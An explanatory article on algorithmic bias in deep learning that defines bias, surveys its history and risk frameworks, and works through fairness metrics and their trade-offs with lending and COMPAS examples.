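# Algorithmic bias in deep learning: how it is measured across domains and why it persists

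## What algorithmic bias is and why it is seen as a general failure

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well an automated system works for different groups of people, or in how it treats them. A face-recognition program may misidentify members of one ethnic group more often than members of another. A lending model may turn down more women than men, and an image generator asked for a pilot may draw a man nearly every time. These results can occur without anyone intending them. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait that evaluators use to check a system for bias, such as race, sex, age or disability. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's errors, decisions or outputs. A disparity is not necessarily unfair, and much of the argument in this field is about which disparities are.

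### How a trained system reaches a decision

Many of the systems at issue are deep neural networks. A network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in data as numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, and produces a result. The weights start out random, so the first results are worthless. Engineers then run the network on a large set of examples that already have an answer, called the label, such as whether a loan applicant repaid or defaulted. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between each result and its label into a penalty. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average penalty, makes those changes, and repeats the step on more examples, often millions of times. Training for chatbots begins the same way, with the next word of a text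 as the label.

Averaging the error over all examples gives larger groups more weight. Suppose group A supplies 95% of the examples and group B 5%. The average error is then 0.95 × (error on A) + 0.05 × (error on B). A change that lowers the error on A by one percentage point and raises the error on B by ten counts as an improvement, because the average falls by 0.45 points. A large network can often fit both groups without this trade-off, but the formula includes no penalty for it.

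For a yes-or-no decision, the network usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that repayment is more likely. The lender picks a threshold and approves everyone who reaches it. A higher threshold means fewer bad loans but also more rejections of people who would have repaid, and the lender, not the network, has to choose that balance.

To check the result, the lender can run the model on past applicants whose outcomes it knows and count the right and wrong decisions. Here is an invented case with 1,000 applicants:

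| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 680 | 60 | 740 |
| Model refuses | 120 | 140 | 260 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Most fairness-testing terms come from this table. The base rate is the share of people for whom the outcome is true, here 80%. The selection rate is the share who get the favourable decision, here 74%. The model approves 680 of the 800 people who repaid, a true positive rate (TPR) of 85%. It also approves 60 of the 200 who defaulted, a false positive rate (FPR) of 30%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is about 92%, because 680 of the 740 people it approves repaid. An auditor looking for bias fills in one such table for each group and compares them. In live use, the middle row is hard to fill in because a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

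### Two things that share a name

Comparing the tables can reveal either of two problems, both of which researchers call bias. One is unequal performance, where the system makes more mistakes, or worse ones, for one group. The other is dependence, where the output varies with group membership, whether or not it is correct. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) defines both formally. Let Y be the true outcome, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the group. Performance is unequal if any measure that compares Ŷ with Y, such as accuracy or the true positive rate, differs between groups. Dependence, which is defined without Y, exists if P(Ŷ | A = a), the probability of a given prediction for members of group a, differs between groups.

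A system can have unequal selection rates without unequal performance, or the reverse. Suppose two banks each have 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. At the first bank, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay, and the model approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes, so its performance is equal on every measure, but the selection rates are 60% and 40%. At the second bank, 50 people in each group would repay, and the model approves 50 from each. It picks the right 50 in group A but chooses at random in group B, where about 25 of the 50 people it approves will default. The selection rates are equal, but the model is right about everyone in group A and only about half of group B.

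Dependence in this sense is a statistical pattern, so the perfect model at the first bank could show it without receiving anyone's group as an input. Equal selection rates also don't prove that a model ignores group membership, since an engineer can produce them by setting a different threshold for each group.

Researchers often confuse unequal performance with dependence on a recorded attribute. Li and colleagues reviewed 415 papers and counted 253 on the first problem and 246 on the second, with some covering both. Several papers gave one problem as their motivation and then worked on the other, and researchers have compared remedies for different problems as if they were alternatives. The formal definitions also count any difference above zero as bias. Two groups' measured rates are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every real system is biased by this standard, and finding that a system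 "has bias" is of little use without knowing the size of the gap and its consequences.

### Harms of allocation and of representation

Disparities also differ in the kind of harm they do. A harm of allocation occurs when a system's output deprives someone of a job, a loan or medical care. A harm of representation occurs when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, covers both. For allocation, it cites healthcare tools that underestimate the needs of patients from marginalised racial and ethnic backgrounds. For representation, it cites image generators that draw pilots as men and hairdressers as women, and that mostly show adults between 18 and 40 when the user gives no age.

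Loan decisions and generated pictures need different tests for bias. A loan decision can, at least in principle, be compared with a true outcome, but a picture of a pilot has no such outcome. The tester must first decide whether the mix of people in the pictures should match the present workforce, match the population, or be evenly split, and the verdict on the same pictures depends on that choice. Google's Gemini showed the risk of a crude choice when it depicted US senators of the 1800s as women of colour and German soldiers of the Second World War as ethnically diverse. The 2025 report tentatively attributes these images to an attempt to ensure diversity that was made without anticipating such requests.

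One output can also cause both kinds of harm. If a chatbot drafts reference letters that describe women as warm and men as brilliant, the letters stereotype both groups, and an employer who relies on them may hire fewer women.

### From 1996 to the present

Concern about algorithmic bias predates deep learning. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed three categories that are still useful as a first classification. Preexisting bias enters the system from society, as when an employer that rarely promoted women supplies its own records as training data. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tool. For example, a search page that lists candidates alphabetically will favour people whose names begin with A. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, with people or for purposes its designers did not plan for. The 2025 report includes a modern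 example of emergent bias, a model meant to support expecting mothers in rural Malawi but trained on data from mothers in urban Canada.

From 2016 on, outsiders began to test systems already in use, and newspapers began to cover the subject. That year, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that the accuracy of three commercial face-analysis products varied by sex and skin tone. Reuters reported the same year that a recruiting program at Amazon had penalised women. Later cases involved named individuals, such as Robert Williams, a Black man whom police arrested after face-recognition software misidentified him.

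### Where risk catalogues put bias

Official surveys of AI risk treated bias as an ordinary defect. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed it among "risks from malfunctions", which are harms that no user intends, and called it well evidenced and still unsolved for general-purpose AI. The full 2025 edition kept it in that category, between unreliability and loss of control, and defined it as "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews". This definition fits unequal performance well but fits the perfect lending model poorly, because that model makes no errors.

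The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has no section on bias. It narrows its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the only malfunctions it covers are unreliability and loss of control. A footnote lists bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts among the issues that the 2025 edition addressed and the new one leaves out. Bengio and colleagues present the report as a complement to assessments of broader concerns such as fairness and human rights, and name the United Nations' scientific panel on AI as one source of these assessments. That panel, a group of 40 scientists and experts according to the UN, produced a preliminary report in time for a meeting of governments in July 2026, with "Human rights, information & democracy" as one of its seven domains.

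In the United States the main reference is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The framework includes fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and divides bias into three kinds. Systemic bias is found in datasets, organisations and the wider society. Computational and statistical bias often stems from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias concerns how people read a system's output and fill in what is missing. The first two roughly match Friedman and Nissenbaum's preexisting and technical bias. The third extends the review of a system to the people who use it, since a perfectly even score can still lead to uneven decisions if officials trust it for some people and override it for others. NIST adds that all three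 can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. In an earlier publication, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, NIST judged that efforts to remedy bias concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked its human and institutional sources.

NIST is replacing this framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, titled the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

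The catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists systemic bias against specific communities separately from unintentional amplification, where a model's outputs are more biased than its training data. For example, if women made up 70% of the nurses in a model's training photos but 95% of the nurses it generated, the training data alone could not explain the result.

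### The claim of a general failure

People describe algorithmic bias as a general failure because it has been found in many kinds of systems. The 2025 report cites racial bias in face recognition, predictions of reoffending, healthcare tools and general-purpose models that answer clinical questions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews bias and fairness in language models, models that also take images as input, and image generators. These systems have different makers, inputs and internal designs, and COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, is a far simpler statistical score than a deep network. The claim to be tested is that similar disparities appear in systems that share little except training on data about people. If it holds, fixing one product at a time will not solve the underlying problem.

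The weak form of the claim is that almost every system shows some disparity, which is close to trivial because any gap so easily meets the formal definitions. The strong form is that the same groups tend to do worse, by margins that matter, and the evidence for this is less consistent. In tests of CV screening and news writing, the 2025 report notes, models often favoured White female names over Black female names, but in some studies Hispanic or Black men had the worst outcomes. Research also covers some groups more than others. Papers at a leading fairness conference in 2023 were twice as likely to address race and gender as age, and there is even less research on disability, caste and tribe. The pattern may therefore look general partly because of what researchers have chosen to study.

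### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept all of these measurements and still object to grouping them under one heading. The 2025 report classes misread faces, a gap in loan approvals, a stereotyped drawing and a chatbot's political slant as bias, though they need different tests and probably different remedies. The review by Li and colleagues supports this objection, because its category of dependence even includes programs that recognise objects by surface texture, where no person is involved. The separate findings still stand, but a count of "biased systems" adds up unlike things. Other critics find the term too mild. Pratyusha Kalluri argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is fair, and a face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone is still a surveillance tool.

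Some disparities also reflect real differences between groups. Diseases are more common in some populations than in others, and a diagnostic model that ignored this would serve patients worse. The 2025 report lists the exclusion of age or gender from healthcare models as a possible source of bias, and says there is no clear way to separate legitimate demographic differences from data that perpetuate bias. This argument is strongest against findings that a model's predictions depend on group membership. It is much weaker as an excuse for unequal performance, because a disease being rarer in one group does not by itself explain why a model misses a larger share of that group's cases, though those cases may be harder to spot. Differences in the records can also result from earlier unfair treatment, such as the unfair mortgage lending to minorities in the United States that the report mentions.

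The last objection is that people make biased decisions too. NIST calls human-cognitive biases "omnipresent" in the design and use of AI, and says that AI systems can amplify inequitable outcomes but can also mitigate them with proper controls. By this argument, a hiring model with a measurable gap may still be an improvement on the managers it replaces. But a model licensed by a thousand employers can reject the same applicant at all of them, while a prejudiced manager affects only one office. On the other hand, an auditor can run a model ten thousand times with a single detail changed, which is impossible with a manager. Judging whether a model made matters better or worse therefore requires the same table of right and wrong decisions for the people who did the job before.

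## Choosing and calculating a fairness metric

Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and somehow knows who would have repaid a loan. In group A 600 people would repay, and in group B 300 would. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, which gives these counts:

| | A: would repay | A: would default | B: would repay | B: would default |
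|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 480 | 80 | 240 | 140 |
| Model refuses | 120 | 320 | 60 | 560 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 300 | 700 |

The model classifies 800 people correctly in each group, but it approves 560 in A and 380 in B. A group metric is a rate, calculated from counts like these, that an auditor compares across groups. The metrics differ mainly in the denominator, which can be all applicants, those who would repay, those who would default, or those the model approved.

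| Metric | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals ÷ all applicants | 56% | 38% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | The same, and approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Approved repayers ÷ all approvals | 85.7% | 63.2% | No |

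The meaning of "positive" varies by domain. In lending it usually stands for repayment and approval, which the applicant wants, so a false positive is someone who gets a loan and defaults. In criminal justice it often stands for the outcome that officials fear. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) counts failure on parole as a positive, so its false positives are people whom the model wrongly marks as a risk.

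### Demographic parity

Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same selection rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the loan applicant. To learn whether the model approves both groups at the same rate, an auditor compares their selection rates, the share of applicants approved in each group. Here the rates are 56% and 38%, a gap of 18 percentage points. The impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 38/56, or 0.68, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

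The main practical advantage of demographic parity is that an auditor can calculate it without outcome data. Kilbertus notes in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) that records often show outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision. In live use, an auditor can therefore calculate selection rates and positive predictive values, but not true or false positive rates.

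*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that a lender can meet the condition by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to cite their failures later as a reason to exclude the rest. Parity would be expensive here even for an honest lender. Raising B's selection rate to 56% means approving 180 of the 620 people the model now refuses. Only 60 of those 620 would repay, so at least 120 of the new loans would default.

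Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity can rule out perfect prediction. In this example, a model that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.5 and look more biased than the present one, which misclassifies 400 people. A defender of demographic parity can reply that the gap in repayment may come from past discrimination, which a perfect forecast would then perpetuate.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

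Hardt and colleagues proposed two metrics that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

Y = 1 means the person would repay. Under this rule, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default (Y = 0), so the false positive rates must also match.

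The lending model satisfies both metrics, as would a perfect model. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the metrics give lenders better incentives. A lender that knows little about a small group can't tell its good applicants from its bad ones, so without a fairness rule, refusing nearly all of them may be cheapest. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve as large a share of good applicants in that group as in other groups. Because the lender can't identify the good ones, it will also approve more bad ones. It bears the resulting loss, which it can reduce by collecting better data.

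Equal opportunity leaves out the people who would default. If the model approved 60% of the defaulters in B instead of 20%, the true positive rates would still match, but 420 people would have taken on a debt they could not repay. Equalized odds would detect this. Both metrics, however, depend on the recorded outcomes being accurate. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Areas with more police have more arrests, so a person with a clean record may simply not have been caught. Equalizing error rates measured against such records would not remove the effect of uneven policing.

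Hardt and colleagues estimated what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed that a loan makes money if the chance of repayment is above 82%. Profits were highest when the lender set a separate threshold for each race. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single threshold, Black applicants who would not default found it much harder to get a loan than such applicants in other groups, and under demographic parity the pattern reversed.

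Equalized odds was expensive because the score predicted repayment better for White applicants than for the other groups. Each threshold sets both a group's true positive rate and its false positive rate, so when a score is more accurate for some groups, there may be no useful set of thresholds that makes both rates match. The lender then has to use two thresholds within a group and choose randomly among applicants who score between them. In effect, it must classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to predict. The exact costs are illustrative, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan, to make the difference between their two metrics easier to see.

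### Predictive parity and calibration within groups

Predictive parity compares people who received the same decision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group B)

This metric matters to anyone who acts on the model's output. An investor who bought these loans would find that 86% of the approved borrowers in A repay but only 63% in B, and might start to treat everyone in B as a greater risk. Berk and colleagues make a similar case for metrics of this kind, because officials who use a risk assessment know the prediction but not the outcome.

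Differences in base rates alone can create a gap in predictive value between groups. In a hypothetical parole example by Berk and colleagues, the model misclassifies 40% of the people who succeed and 40% of those who fail, for both women and men. Half of the women succeed but only a third of the men do, so 40% of the predictions of success are wrong for women and 57% for men. The lending model has the same problem. The next section explains why no imperfect model can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when base rates differ.

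Predictive parity does not account for the people a model rejects. The lender could raise B's predictive value to 85.7% by approving only 70 people in that group, 60 of whom would repay. The two groups' predictive values would then match, but 240 of B's 300 good borrowers would be denied a loan.

Calibration within groups applies to the score that a model produces before anyone sets a threshold. With S for the score, it requires that for every value s

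P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B) = s

A score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of repayment, whoever receives it. Suppose the lender gives every approved applicant a score of 0.77 and every refused applicant 0.17. Both scores are right overall, because 720 of the 940 approved applicants and 180 of the 1,060 refused applicants would repay, but they are wrong within each group. Among approved applicants, 0.77 is too low for group A, where 86% would repay, and too high for group B, where 63% would.

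A lender can take a calibrated score at face value, whatever the applicant's group. But calibration is weak protection against discrimination. If 60% of applicants in A and 30% in B would repay, giving everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a threshold of 0.5 would approve all of A and none of B. Hardt and colleagues accordingly regard a closely related property, that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in every group, as a sign that the score makes full use of group membership rather than as a guard against discrimination. Calibration also does not guarantee predictive parity. If most approved applicants in A score 0.9 and most in B score 0.6, borrowers in B will default more often even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

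### Where group metrics run out

All of these metrics use only the group, the outcome and the model's output. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to show what this leaves out. In one, the best available score combines a person's financial record with a trait such as the language spoken at home, which reveals the group but gives no other information about repayment. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Only the first score looks like profiling, but they chose the numbers so that groups, outcomes and scores have identical statistics in both cases. Any group metric must therefore give the same result for both. They conclude that such a metric can identify a concern that needs investigation but cannot prove a system fair or unfair.

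### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule about individuals, which is that similar people should receive similar treatment. It needs a measure of how far apart two people are for the task at hand, d(x, y), which runs from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way up to 1. The model M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures the difference between two people's probabilities. For every pair of people, the rule is

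D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes-or-no loan, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's must be between 60% and 80%. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because it approves one applicant for certain and refuses another whose score is slightly lower. To comply, a lender would need to randomize some decisions near the threshold.

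The rule stops a lender from filling a quota with unsuitable applicants, since equally good applicants must have roughly equal chances. But d, the measure of distance between two people, is difficult to choose. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the choice is among the hardest parts of their scheme. Berk and colleagues left this definition of fairness off their own list because they considered it unusable in practice, partly because the distance can depend on the units of measurement. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to rate a small sample of pairs, but no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

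*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists as a drawback that the rule also does little for people who are far apart. If most people in B are much poorer than most people in A, and d depends on wealth, the rule allows a lender to treat the groups very differently. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups are close together under d. Much of the argument about what is fair is therefore about how to choose d. Someone who believes that B's applicants are poorer because of discrimination could adjust d to bring the groups closer together, which Dwork and colleagues discuss as a form of affirmative action.

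### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person in another group. Write G for the group, X for the other recorded facts and U for background factors that the group does not influence. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every prediction y and every other group g′,

P(Ŷ(G←g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

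The left side is the chance of a given prediction for the person as they are, and the right side is the chance if they had belonged to g′. Calculating the right side requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe what influences what. The analyst infers the person's U from their record, changes the group in the equations, and recalculates everything that depends on the group.

Suppose, for example, that aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of this group, even if it never asks about ethnicity. The pricing is not counterfactually fair, because the same driver in another group might have bought a blue car and paid less. Kusner and colleagues show that in a simple linear version of this example, adding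 ethnicity to the model removes the problem, because the model can then separate the group's taste in cars from aggression.

Counterfactual fairness is easy to confuse with a counterfactual test, in which an auditor changes only a group signal, such as the name on an application, and compares the outputs. This test leaves income and schooling unchanged. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever group membership would have influenced, so a model that ignores names can still be unfair by this definition.

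A model that predicts every default correctly can still fail counterfactual fairness, the criterion proposed by Kusner and colleagues. Suppose prejudiced employers keep some members of group B out of work and those people then default on their loans. The model satisfies equalized odds but is unfair under the counterfactual criterion, because the defaults result from treatment outside the borrowers' control. The two criteria reflect a disagreement about what a lender owes its applicants, which better data would not resolve.

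Kusner and colleagues tried the method on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out those two. Two counterfactually fair models, with different causal assumptions, had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, modest increases of about 5% and 6% over the model with all the data. The evidence on fairness is harder to assess, because the researchers checked the ordinary models for unfairness by assuming that one of their own causal models was true.

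In general, many different sets of equations fit the same data, and Kusner and colleagues accept that no experiment can fully settle which set is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the analyst must first decide which hypothetical worlds to consider. An applicant born into another group might have had a different school, job and address, and it is unclear how much of the original person would remain.

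Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the causal modelling behind counterfactual fairness achieves little, because any model that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial change makes any model with demographic parity counterfactually fair. If this is right, an auditor could skip the causal model and compare selection rates across groups. In tests on several datasets, two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

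### Worst-group performance

An auditor who looks only at gaps between groups may reward a lender for serving one group worse. Worst-group performance avoids this by reporting accuracy for the group where it is lowest, which is the minimum over groups of P(Ŷ = Y | group). The lending model is 80% accurate for both groups, so its worst-group performance is 80%. If a new model were 95% accurate for group A and 85% for group B, the accuracy gap would grow from zero to 10 points, but decisions would be more accurate for both groups and worst-group performance would rise to 85%.

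Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, so it can hide a serious problem. A model that refused everyone in group B would be 70% accurate for that group, because 700 of its 1,000 members would default. An auditor concerned about borrowers who would repay can instead report the lowest true positive rate of any group. Neither figure shows how much better the other groups fare, so either works best alongside a measure of the gap.

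### Combinations of groups

Equal rates for each group can conceal unequal rates for parts of it. Split the lending example by sex and suppose that these are the true positive rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 255 of 300 (85%) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Group B | 105 of 150 (70%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| All | 360 of 450 (80%) | 360 of 450 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |

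The model passes equal opportunity tests between groups A and B and between men and women, but it rejects 30% of the good borrowers among men in group B and only 10% among women in group B.

A model can meet a fairness metric for each race and each sex but still be unfair to particular combinations of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party, though the unfairness can also be accidental. In their extreme example, a model approves all Black men and all White women and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. They found similar, less artificial violations after applying standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026),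 a 2019 follow-up study found that common methods for making models fair often equalised the main groups but left substantial gaps between the combinations.

The obvious remedy is to test every combination, but their number grows fast. With d protected attributes there are 2^d groups, so 18 attributes give 262,144. An auditor can't demand equality for every conceivable set of people either, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the test to groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from protected attributes. For selection rates, they require for each such group g that

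(share of people in g) × |overall selection rate − selection rate in g| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. With γ at 0.01, the selection rate of a group that makes up half the applicants may differ from the overall rate by 2 points. For a group that makes up 2% of them, the limit is 50 points. Kearns and colleagues consider some such allowance necessary, since the data say little about very small groups, but it leaves those groups with almost no protection.

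An auditor can search this many groups by training a second program to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the program succeeds, it has found a group that the model treats unusually. Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method can do this search in the worst case, but ordinary learning programs worked in practice. On a dataset about crime in American communities, they trained models with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large set of groups defined by 18 attributes, and the models still made useful predictions.

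Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed independently, does the same for scores. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large family of groups, so a score of 0.7 should mean roughly a 70% chance of repayment among older women in B as well as in B as a whole.

### How small samples mislead

Testing more combinations leaves fewer people in each, and rates from a few people are unreliable. If a true positive rate p comes from n people, a common approximation for its 95% confidence interval is

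p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an auditor repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. With 50 people and a measured rate of 80%, the standard error is 0.057 and the interval runs from about 69% to 91%. All 50 must be people who would repay, and finding them takes about 167 applicants in a group with a base rate of 30%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people, and an interval of plus or minus 2 points would require about 1,540 people who would repay.

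The difference between two groups' rates carries the sampling error of both. If two samples of 50 each have a rate near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. In the table above, the interval runs from about 63% to 77% for men in B and from 85% to 95% for women in B, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Hardt and colleagues assumed large samples, so they could ignore sampling error in their theory, but an auditor with a few dozen people per group has to account for it.

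Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 95% confidence level and no real gaps exist, the chance of finding at least one apparent gap is 64%. Estimates of worst-group performance have a related problem, because the lowest of many noisy figures is often low by chance. The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find a gap in a small group as evidence that the model treats that group equally. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or for differences between the sampled applicants and the people the model will be used on.

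### What researchers use

In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler (2026) reviewed 312 articles from 2015 to early 2025 that examined the fairness of predictions on real-world data. The articles used 144 mathematically distinct metrics, with a median of three per article. Metrics calculated from a table of right and wrong decisions accounted for 787 of the 989 uses, or about 80%. Measures such as equalized odds and demographic parity were the most common. Nine in ten articles studied yes-or-no predictions, which these metrics suit. Text generators need other tests, such as BBQ, a set of questions used to test for stereotypes.

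In 75% of the articles, the only justification for the choice of metric was that earlier work had used the same one, and just 5% gave evidence that it suited the case at hand. This matters because there are so many metrics that it is easy to report only those a system passes, which critics call "fairness washing". For example, the lender in this section could truthfully advertise that it satisfies equalized odds and leave out its impact ratio of 0.68. Putman and colleagues also found that only eight articles compared an algorithm with human decision-makers. Two consulted people who apply the algorithm in their work, and none consulted the people it makes predictions about.

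## Why fairness metrics conflict and how to choose between them

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a 1-to-10 score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the case against it. Reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They checked which defendants were arrested again within two years, and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, or a "positive".

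| | Black: new arrest | Black: no new arrest | White: new arrest | White: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (5 to 10) | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Not flagged (1 to 4) | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome and found that both kinds of COMPAS error favoured White defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants lower risk.

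Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied by comparing people with the same prediction. Among those flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again, a gap just small enough to be sampling error. By this measure, called predictive parity, COMPAS was fair. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended it on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for either race.

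All of these percentages are correct and come from the same table. The disagreement also doesn't depend on the cutoff ProPublica chose. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the error rates were still far apart at a cutoff of 7, which some critics preferred.

### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova showed that a single equation links the figures on both sides. Take a group of n people with base rate p. The model's true positives number n × p × TPR, and its false positives number n × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false positives to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

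FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only the first term, p/(1 − p), can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, which makes this term about 1.06 and 0.65. If COMPAS had matched its overall PPV of 61.4% and TPR of 62.6% for both races, its false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants.

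The lending example has a wider gap in base rates, 60% in group A and 30% in group B. For B to match A's PPV of 85.7% and TPR of 80%, its FPR must be 3/7 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 5.7%, against 20% in A. The model could then approve only 40 of B's 700 defaulters, instead of the 140 it would approve at A's FPR. Better data on B might make that possible, but a defaulter in A would then be three and a half times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in B.

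The equation allows one exception, when a model's positive predictions are never wrong. PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, and the true positive rates can also match. A lender that approved only applicants certain to repay could satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds while turning away many good borrowers.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people with a positive outcome, and the same for people with a negative outcome. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts every outcome perfectly.

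The proof is short. With a calibrated score, 100 people who score 0.7 have 70 positives among them, which is also the sum of their scores. Adding over all scores, the total for a group equals its number of positives. Let y be the average score of people with a positive outcome and x the average for everyone else. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

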